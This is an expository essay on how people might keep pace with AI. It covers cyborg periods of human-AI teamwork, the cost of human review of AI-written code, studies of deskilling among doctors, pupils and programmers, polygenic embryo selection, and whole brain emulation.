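The essay placed high-level decisions in organisations in the human period, visual art, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess) in the AI period. Those judgements date from 2023, and programming especially has changed a lot since then. The essay allows that a cyborg period could be very short, that some fields might skip it, and that others might never reach the AI period. It also says global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades, so these periods apparently have no standard length.

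Licklider predicted a similar interim period in 1960, but he wrote about thinking in general. The claim that fields will change at different times matters because a change in one field affects the others. If AI becomes very good at helping people negotiate before it becomes very good at AI research, people might use it to agree on limits for more powerful systems. If AI first becomes good at research and at spreading ideas, they may have less time to agree, and an ideology that treats handing power to AI as a virtue could become popular. *Cyborg Periods* presents these as possible stories rather than forecasts, and calls it doubtful that anyone can predict the order.

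It also suggests that people will have the most influence during the cyborg periods, because teams can do more than people could before and know more about what advanced AI looks like. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. This seems reasonable, though the same teams can use their extra power to build the next AI sooner, which would shorten the period.

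It can be hard to tell which period a field is in. Commenters on the essay disagreed even about chess. One pointed out that a person with an engine can always play the engine's move, so the team can't be worse than the engine. That is true of someone who never overrides the engine, but she adds nothing to the team. Another commenter imagined human advice that is worse than the AI's in 99.9 per cent of cases. The remaining 0.1 per cent would be valuable only if someone could reliably identify those cases.

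The same commenter offered a more precise definition, based on the best way to split a $1,000 project budget between people and AI. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, the best split includes both, and would still include both if either became about ten times more or less expensive. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, because moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse. By this definition, chess could be in the AI period even if correspondence players still find a few improvements, since their wages might produce better ones if spent on more computing power.

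An advantage of this definition is that people could measure it by recording AI's share of spending in a field and how that share changes. But actual spending reflects laws, habits and contracts as well as what works best. It is also unclear how the definition applies to a person who only says what she wants. The commenter thought that people's preferences and feedback would remain valuable even alongside a well-aligned AI (one that tries to do what people want), and was unsure which period that belonged to. The landlord who asks an agent to plant her fields spends nothing on human planning, but someone still has to decide to grow rice.

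*Cyborg Periods* recommends practising teamwork with AI before it becomes urgent. People would need to learn a system's strengths and weaknesses, work out how to divide problems with it, and build suitable interfaces. It gives the example of cyborgism, a proposal to speed up AI safety research by having a person steer a language model closely instead of delegating the research to an agent. One tool for this, Loom, displays several possible continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The researcher follows a promising branch, discards the others, and adds her own words when the model strays from the subject.

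In cyborgism, the person makes far more of the choices than someone who gives an agent a goal and comes back the next day. Supporters say that she is the only one steering, which is probably too strong, since she chooses from branches that the model has proposed. She also has to read all those branches, and critics have objected that this puts a low limit on how much faster the research can go.

### The slowest part of the job

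Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how low the limit is. In a software job that takes 100 hours, a programmer might spend 80 hours writing the code and a colleague 20 hours reviewing it. If an AI system takes over the writing and keeps getting faster, the human review still takes 20 hours.

| Speed of writing | Writing time | Review time | Total time | Speed of whole job | Review as share of total |
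|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours | 1 × | 20% |
| 2 times faster | 40 hours | 20 hours | 60 hours | 1.7 × | 33% |
| 10 times faster | 8 hours | 20 hours | 28 hours | 3.6 × | 71% |
| 100 times faster | 0.8 hours | 20 hours | 20.8 hours | 4.8 × | 96% |
| Instant | 0 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 5 × | 100% |

Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so the whole job can go at most five times faster. In general, if a fraction *h* of the original time can't be shortened and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. As *s* grows, this approaches 1/*h* but never exceeds it. The same limit applied to what Licklider could gain by handing his preparation to a computer.

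The calculation assumes that the review takes as long as it did before. It might take longer, because the reviewer can no longer ask the programmer why he wrote something a certain way. If it took 30 hours, the job could never go more than 3.3 times faster. Hiring more reviewers would let a firm handle more jobs at once, but it wouldn't shorten any one job unless the reviewers could divide the review.

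The last column of the table shows why people will want to drop the review. When the writing took 80 hours, the review was a fairly small part of the job. Once the AI is 100 times faster, the review takes up nearly all the remaining time. Making the AI another ten times faster would save about 43 minutes, while halving the review would save ten hours. A firm that stopped reviewing would finish in 48 minutes, 26 times as fast as a competitor that kept the human review.

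This can happen even if nobody dislikes reviewers. Samuel Butler's attacker argued that people who neglect the best machines will lose to those who use them, and a firm that lets its machine work unchecked has a similar advantage. It will keep that advantage until a missed mistake does more harm than the saved time was worth.

The pressure is strongest where the fastest actor wins. In the LessWrong discussion about chess, one participant noted that automated stock traders can react in under ten milliseconds, while a person needs about 250. Requiring a person to approve every trade would make the system at least 25 times slower, even if she always agreed at once. Another participant replied that speed matters less for many important decisions. Deciding 100 times faster whom to hire, or how to design a mass-produced object, has little value if it takes months or years to find out whether the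 decision was good.

### When the review is worth keeping

A review is easiest to justify if it catches mistakes. Suppose the AI leaves a serious mistake in one job out of 50, and the reviewer catches half of these mistakes. Reviewing 100 jobs then takes her 2,000 hours and prevents one serious mistake. That time is well spent if the mistake would shut down a hospital's computers, but probably not if it would put the wrong logo on a web page.

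Suppose the AI improves until it makes a serious mistake in only one job out of 5,000. If the reviewer still catches half, she has to review for 200,000 hours to prevent one mistake. She may also introduce mistakes by "correcting" code that was right. If she does so once in 200 jobs, then before the improvement she prevents two mistakes for every one she causes, but afterward she causes 50 for every one she prevents, even though she is no worse at her job. This is how a task can cross the boundary that *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* describes.

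Before keeping or dropping a review on these grounds, a firm should compare reviewed work with work the AI did alone. Showing that the reviewer does better with AI than without it would be evidence only of augmentation. The firm would also need to follow the results long enough to see rare mistakes. At one mistake in 5,000 jobs, a trial of 100 jobs would probably find none, with or without the reviewer.

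A firm can save time by reviewing only a sample of its jobs. If it picks one job in ten at random for the full 20-hour review, the average review time falls to two hours per job. If the AI writes instantly, the firm can then complete work at up to 50 times its original rate. Sampling won't stop mistakes in the other nine jobs, but it will give some idea of how common they are. The firm could also review every job that might do irreversible damage and only a sample of the rest, provided someone can tell in advance which jobs are dangerous. Automated tests can save time too, although tests written by the same AI may reflect its misunderstandings.

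Some reasons for keeping the review don't require the reviewer to be better than the AI at writing code. A program can work perfectly and still do something its users never wanted, and the reviewer may know this because she has talked to them or is one of them. She can also refuse to release the program, which gives the people affected by it some power over it. These reasons could justify a slower process even after an accuracy test had gone against her. They would not justify keeping a reviewer who approves whatever appears on her screen, since she adds 20 hours without exercising any judgement.

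How long a person can do this job properly depends partly on how she learned it. The reviewer in the example presumably learned to spot mistakes by writing code and making mistakes herself, and she may lose some of that ability now that the AI writes the code.

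## How relying on a tool changes its user's skills

A reviewer who no longer writes code is in much the same position as the plant operators described in Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*. They worked in factories and power stations where a computer ran the process and a person stood by in case something went wrong. Designers tended to automate whatever they could and leave operators with the tasks they couldn't think how to automate. The operators therefore had to handle the hard cases without the easy ones they might have practised on.

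When an experienced operator moves a plant's output to a new level, he makes a few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching screens may become a beginner again. He also has to take over when something is probably wrong with the plant, and he may not be able to tell whether the fault or his own clumsiness is causing the swings in output. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Some people worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would have no chance to acquire them.

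Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators write down the readings, but found that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training. A more reliable system gives its user less practice at catching failures. Someone who gives an AI system ten jobs a day, five days a week, has a failure to catch about once a week if the system fails once in 50 jobs. If it fails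 once in 5,000, they have one about every two years, and may well have forgotten what a failure looks like.

Bainbridge relied on other people's studies of plant operators and pilots, who control physical processes in real time. Her argument is plausible for doctors, pupils and programmers, but applying it to them requires separate evidence.

### With the tool, without it, and over time

Salomon separated what a person can do with a tool from what stays with her afterwards. Researchers can also follow her unaided ability over months and years, and a good result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The consultants could do much more with the AI but lost the new abilities without it, and Wiles and colleagues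 compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". The later test showed that the consultants hadn't learned data science, which their assisted work alone couldn't have shown. It didn't show that AI had harmed them, since they had no such skills to begin with.

We would need to compare people with their own earlier performance to find a loss of skill, and with similar people who didn't have the tool to find learning that never happened. A single test soon after the tool is removed also can't distinguish permanent damage from a few days of adjustment.

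Most data on AI use comes from the companies that supply the AI, and it covers tasks and outputs. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that such records don't show whether users are becoming better at doing the same tasks without AI. Fan claims only that present measurements can't show whether AI has eroded skills across the population.

### Doctors who already had the skill

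In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done in the three months after.

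Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After they had started using it, the figure for patients they examined without it was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

This result is worrying, but patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients in the second period,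 a lower rate than they had achieved earlier without it. Either their skills had declined more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

If the doctors did get worse, lack of practice seems an unlikely reason. In the second period, they did 648 of their 1,382 procedures without AI, which is much more manual work than the short spell in every shift that Bainbridge suggested. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that people who are used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

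A Norwegian trial from June 2026 didn't find the same drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more:

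| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Their detection rate of 36.3 per cent in the last phase is weak evidence of lasting learning, because three of the doctors with lower detection rates did very few procedures in that phase, which raised the average. The difference almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for who did each procedure.

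The trial is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish drop might reflect a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

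There is little other evidence on doctors. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is more optimistic, based on a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced. But that study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

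### People who are still learning

School pupils have fewer skills to lose, but relying on a tool can keep them from learning new ones. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that about fifty classes took part in four ninety-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave pupils hints instead of simply giving them answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. A control group had no AI.

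*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working-paper version, reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the control group, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. After losing access, the GPT Base group did 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

The practice scores alone would have misled a teacher into thinking that both programs were teaching a great deal of mathematics. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor did far less damage, but the huge advantage it gave pupils during practice doesn't seem to have led to a comparable one when they worked alone.

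Shen and Tamkin gave 52 adult programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026), but Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

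The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors. The typical participant in that group had three, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio worked.

They also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
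|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

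These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment as a whole is stronger evidence because it assigned AI access at random, but it covers about an hour of learning by people who didn't need Trio for their jobs. It shows that the participants with AI learned less, but not that they lost any programming ability or would still be behind after a month of working with Trio.

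*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study from the MIT Media Lab, got more attention than its evidence deserves. According to the University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025), people who relied on a language model to write essays gradually became less original and remembered less of their own work, and electrical recordings showed more brain activity when people wrote unaided. The study was small, and we would expect less brain activity whenever a machine does some of the task. Brain activity during a task also doesn't measure how well someone can write the following week. The Cape Town commentary acknowledges that nobody knows whether there are long-term effects on the brain.

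### Does it matter, if the tool is reliable?

Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, and few of them miss it. An accountant who practised sums by hand every morning in case her calculator broke would have less time to learn tax law. Even *Doom Researching*, which raises serious concerns about AI, accepts that calculators, notes and reminders can support thinking, but it objects to handing over work that people have to do themselves to learn or exercise judgement. On this view, McLuhan was right that a tool can numb the ability it replaces, but the time saved is sometimes worth that loss.

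Letting a skill fade because a tool can do the work looks worse if the user could lose access to the tool. Calculators are cheap, many companies make them, and they work without a network, whereas an AI service can fail or become too expensive. Losing access matters more when the user can't wait. A writer whose chatbot is down can usually finish tomorrow, but a doctor may already have started the procedure. Bainbridge similarly noted that shutting down a process when its automation fails is sensible in some factories but not in an aircraft in flight.

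The reply also assumes that the user doesn't need the lost skill to catch the tool's mistakes. With a calculator, most mistakes come from pressing the wrong key, and a rough idea of the answer is enough to notice them. Mistakes in a program written by AI can be much harder to see, and Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind in debugging. Anthropic, which makes AI coding tools and employs Tamkin, agrees that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI when the stakes are high. This objection could weaken as AI improves, because a second system might check the first more reliably than a person could, though somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the second system.

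The reply seems weakest when the lost skill is the judgement a person uses to direct the tool. The landlord can forget how to multiply and still control her paddy fields, but if she stops walking round them, she may no longer know which ones flood or what the planters complain about, and so struggle to tell a foolish plan from a sensible one. She would also find it hard to notice what she had lost. The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of loss, because finding adenomas, solving school mathematics problems and debugging a short program all have right answers, and judgement about what is worth doing is harder to test.

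### Hints instead of answers

The results for GPT Tutor suggest that a tool's design can prevent much of the harm. Some AI help also teaches people. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people, in which those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, against 1.85 per cent for those who got none. The difference between ChatGPT's help and help written by human tutors was not statistically significant. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainee doctors who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but they studied the past records of only six people.

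Making a tool slower or more awkward is probably not enough to protect its user's skills. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, but they took longer and scored no better on the quiz. Telling people not to use AI may not work either. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

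To find out which designs work, Fan proposes randomly varying whether AI gives people answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work, then testing what they can do alone. With the participants' consent, researchers would link the test results to records of how they normally use AI. This would help separate the effect of a design from the habits of the people who choose it.

Even a design that works has to compete with tools that simply give the answer. A school can choose GPT Tutor for its pupils, but a programmer with a deadline will probably want the code, and her employer may not want to pay for skills that she could take to another firm. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, learning took little extra time. The people who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes, two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. If an agent could finish the same tasks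 in one minute, the difference would be 21 minutes.

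## Genetic enhancement and brain emulation, 2014 to 2026

Changing the brain itself would avoid one problem with relying on software, because a person born with a better memory would keep it even if her tools were taken away. It might also help people judge what their software does. Researchers have worked out embryo selection in more detail than any other proposal. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory, and someone must choose which embryo to implant first. Clinics already test embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked what parents might gain by choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

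Intelligence depends on thousands of DNA differences, nearly all with tiny effects. Researchers predict it with a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects.

### The best of ten embryos

The expected gain in IQ points is the product of three numbers:

gain = E(*n*) × *r* × *s*

- E(*n*) is how far the best of *n* embryos should lie above the average one. It is the expected largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
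- *r* is the accuracy of the score within families, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.
- *s* is the spread among siblings in the genetic part of IQ, measured as a standard deviation.

For ten embryos, E(*n*) is about 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom used a spread of 7.5 points. That figure would be right if genes accounted for half the variation in IQ and half of that genetic variation lay within families, since 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. With an idealised predictor, *r* is 1, and the best of ten embryos should beat a randomly chosen one by 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post discussing their figures, compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

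Real predictors are less accurate. The best published accuracy within families by 2026 seems to come from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), which estimates from sibling comparisons that a score one standard deviation higher goes with an IQ about 0.448 standard deviations, or 6.7 points, higher. But siblings' scores have about half the variance of strangers' scores, and so about 0.71 times the standard deviation, which makes one standard deviation among siblings worth about 4.75 points. That is 63 per cent of the idealised 7.5, so *r* is 0.63 and the gain from ten embryos falls to about 7.3 points.

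| Embryos to choose from | E(*n*) | Gain with idealised predictor | Gain with 2026 predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 14.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from ten to 100 adds less than the first ten did, even with a perfect score.

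The 7.3 points include a correction for unreliable tests. One of the two groups of siblings took a test of only 13 questions, so luck affected their scores as well as ability. Without the correction, that group's results imply a gain of about 5.8 points. The correction is standard. A more serious reason for caution is that the score belongs to a commercial product, and the paper omits the details of how to construct it. One of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless it included them, and the journal's editor acknowledged that nobody can independently verify the score's accuracy without them.

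*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more pessimistic. It estimates that selecting among ten embryos with any score of this kind could add at most 6 IQ points, because a large study of siblings found that common DNA differences explained only 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families. An earlier score that explained 4.9 per cent would add about 3.6 points by the same arithmetic. Part of the disagreement is probably about test noise, which also lowers the 14 per cent figure. The essay adds that a person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart typically differ by 8 points.

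All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. Often it doesn't, because it fails to survive freezing or to implant, and the parents move on to the next one. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, IVF patients typically have only about five embryos. It calculated that using a score from 2016 could add about 3 points when choosing from ten embryos under ideal conditions, but only 0.39 or 0.68 points after accounting for the losses in two real groups of patients. Better scores would raise those figures but wouldn't prevent the losses.

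Nobody has yet measured the gain directly. According to the same page, the first baby chosen with polygenic scores was born in mid-2020, so that child is now about six. Researchers have, however, compared height predictions with the actual heights of grown siblings. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven of 28 large families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

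### What companies sell, and what geneticists doubt

The company Herasight sells a test that it says can predict an embryo's IQ, according to Eurofertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026), a page on a fertility website. The page adds that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine and the American College of Medical Genetics consider such screening unready for clinical use. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says the technology is ready, but the evidence it presents concerns 17 diseases rather than intelligence. It also says that customers can't interpret a company's results unless the company validates its scores properly and discloses its methods. Live Science (2026) agrees that companies should disclose their methods but doubts that anything will make them do so. There is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents use it, little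 compels companies to name the studies they rely on, and companies rarely face consequences for misleading advertising.

Within-family tests matter because a score can predict well for the wrong reasons. If a DNA difference is common in a well-off ethnic group, children who carry it will do better at school on average even if it has no effect on their brains, and a score built from unrelated people will include it as a gene for doing well. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes early studies that made this mistake. Comparing siblings is a fairer test because they share a home and a family background. UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine quotes Emily Merchant as saying that the latest score for years of schooling explains about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. The intelligence score in *Interpreting Polygenic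 Prediction* did better, losing only about 12 per cent of its predictive power in the paper's main group of siblings.

Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies, who were mostly European. Merchant says the schooling score explains almost none of the variation among people of colour. The 2026 intelligence score kept about 66 per cent of its effect among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the second group had only 136 people. If the loss is similar among siblings, the gain of 7.3 points would fall to about 4.8 for African Americans and 4.3 for East Asian Americans.

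Another worry is that selecting for intelligence will also select for something harmful, because the same DNA can affect many traits. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* tested for links with 20 psychological traits in children and found mostly beneficial ones, such as fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and no significant link with autistic symptoms. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study compared unrelated children, who might differ for family reasons, and they were only nine or ten when assessed. Some genetic findings also remain unexplained. In one analysis, DNA differences that went with higher IQ in the children who carried them tended to go with lower IQ in children whose parents carried them but did not pass them on. *Science fictions* doubts that genes really work in opposite directions like this and suspects an undetected source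 of error, which might also distort the scores.

Parents may not want to maximise IQ. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents don't just pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If parents gave equal weight to IQ and one unrelated health score, the expected gain in IQ would fall by a factor of √2, from 7.3 points to about 5.2.

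### Many generations in a laboratory

Larger gains would require more than one round of selection. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing the method in its current form in 2009. In the version that he and Bostrom published in 2014, scientists would:

1. test a number of embryos and select the best;
2. take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm, within six months or less;
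3. combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
4. repeat until the changes add up to something large.

The philosopher Sparrow (2013) called this "in vitro eugenics" and noted that it would take scientists through several human generations in the laboratory.

Five rounds of picking the best of ten with the idealised predictor would add 57.5 points if every round worked as well as the first. Later rounds would probably add less, since selection uses up the variation it depends on. Such a number is also hard to interpret, because the scores are based on people within the ordinary human range and may fail for combinations of genes that nobody has ever had. The children would be less closely related to the people raising them, since the process needs many donors to avoid inbreeding.

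The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes steady progress, mostly in rats and mice, with some work in human cells. No laboratory is known to have completed even one full round in humans, so claims about the results are conjecture.

Editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of waiting for a lucky combination. Selection can use a score based on DNA differences that merely tend to be inherited along with the ones that affect the brain, just as a doctor can predict lung disease from a smoker's yellow fingers. Changing those differences wouldn't help, so editors would have to find the real causes, each of which adds very little, and then make a great many changes without damaging anything else. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says that methods could not yet safely make more than a few different edits. In SynBioBeta's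 *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Anomaly says that making many edits at once may be "quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, the alternative to editing, but the technical difficulty is real. Nobody has shown that editing makes a person more intelligent.

Editing an adult's brain would be harder still. The editing agent would have to reach billions of cells, and some of the relevant genes may have had their effect before birth. Nathan Helm-Burger, who once studied this kind of enhancement as a neuroscientist, discusses it in *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, written with mishka. He thinks it may take longer than emulating a human brain and is almost certainly irrelevant to the next ten years.

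### The generational delay

Parents who choose an embryo in late 2026 will have a baby in 2027. The child will turn 20 in 2047 and might finish a doctorate around 2052. If laboratories perfected repeated selection in 2036 and five rounds took two and a half years, the first children would be born around 2039 and reach 25 in about 2064. Engelbart wanted his programmers to build tools that would help them build the next tools sooner. A similar cycle in genetics, in which cleverer children grew up to improve the field, would take about 25 years each time.

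*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* predicts significant but probably not drastic effects from ordinary selection over 50 years. Even a small average gain could make a difference at the top of the range. If IQ follows a normal distribution and selection adds 7.3 points, scores above 145 become roughly three and a half times as common among the selected children. If these children made up a tenth of all births, their generation would have about a quarter more people with such scores. That might be very good for science, but people with such scores already exist, and the additional ones would still work at human speed.

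A drug could benefit adults the same day they take it. Caffeine and prescription stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil can help people stay awake or concentrate, but their effects on healthy, rested people's thinking are generally small and inconsistent, and people can feel sharper without doing better work. Small effects could still add up. In one well-known thought experiment, a safe drug that made each of the world's ten million scientists 1 per cent more productive would be worth 100,000 extra scientists. But the same pill would still give only 1 per cent the following year, whereas software can keep improving. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) considers attaching lab-grown brain tissue that could keep growing, but simply assumes that more tissue means more thinking power.

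### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, because it would start from an adult. The aim is a computer model that produces behavior through the same internal processes as the brain it copies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could write like her, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something. An emulation would have her memory of the event or could report that she had none.

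The work has four main steps:

1. Researchers scan the brain. They record the activity of its neurons while the animal is alive. After its death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them, usually with an electron microscope.
2. They reconstruct the wiring. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. People then correct the mistakes.
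3. They simulate the network, with a model neuron for each real one, and adjust its settings until its activity resembles the recordings.
4. They validate the result by testing whether it predicts activity it has not seen, and whether it makes a simulated or robotic body behave as the animal did.

Progress depends heavily on the size of the brain, as the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues makes clear:

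| Animal | Wiring | Recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half of its neurons at once | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain photographed, with corrections under way | About 80 per cent of the brain | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
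| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with some 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Very small areas, in patients | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons |

The human-sized networks show that computers can run a network as large as a human brain. They don't copy any particular person's wiring, so none of them is an emulation of a person.

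The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young fish's. The photographs of a human brain would need at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of storage before compression. Simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single graphics processor holds, though one such processor could already do the calculations fast enough.

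More money might solve those problems, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe others that it might not. Researchers don't know which details a faithful copy needs. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts, and the signalling chemicals that change how whole circuits behave may matter as much as the wiring. Researchers can image a dead brain years later, but they have to record a living one while it works, and no method has yet captured every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. This may remain impossible for large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to study worms, fish and flies to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, then apply the rules to mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

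### Would a fast copy keep pace for the rest of us?

If the method worked and a computer ran a copy of a good researcher 100 times faster than her brain, the copy would get through a year of thinking in less than four days. It could also copy itself and wouldn't age. In pure mathematics it might nearly match a very capable AI, at least in speed. In biology it would spend most of its time waiting for cells to grow, much as the fast programmer in the earlier example had to wait for the review.

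Whether this counts as people keeping pace depends on which people we mean. Known methods of scanning a whole brain at this level of detail destroy it, so the original researcher would be dead. If she would regard the copy as her own continued life, she has kept pace. Her colleagues have not, because they could no more follow 100 years of her thinking in one year than they could follow an AI's, and they might have as little say over what she did with it. They would have some advantages over people dealing with an AI, since they would know what sort of person she had been and she would understand their interests from her own experience. Vinge's worry about a superhuman elite still applies to her, especially if only a few people could afford to become copies.

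The copied researcher might also change. mishka and Helm-Burger discuss limiting such copies to the changes that a biological brain could undergo. A copy would know that exceeding this limit could make it far more capable, and competition would push it to do so. For example, it might edit itself to care a little more about work. The edited version would care less about everything else and so find the next edit easier to accept. After enough edits, it would be hard to say how much remained of the researcher whom the copy was meant to help keep pace with technology.

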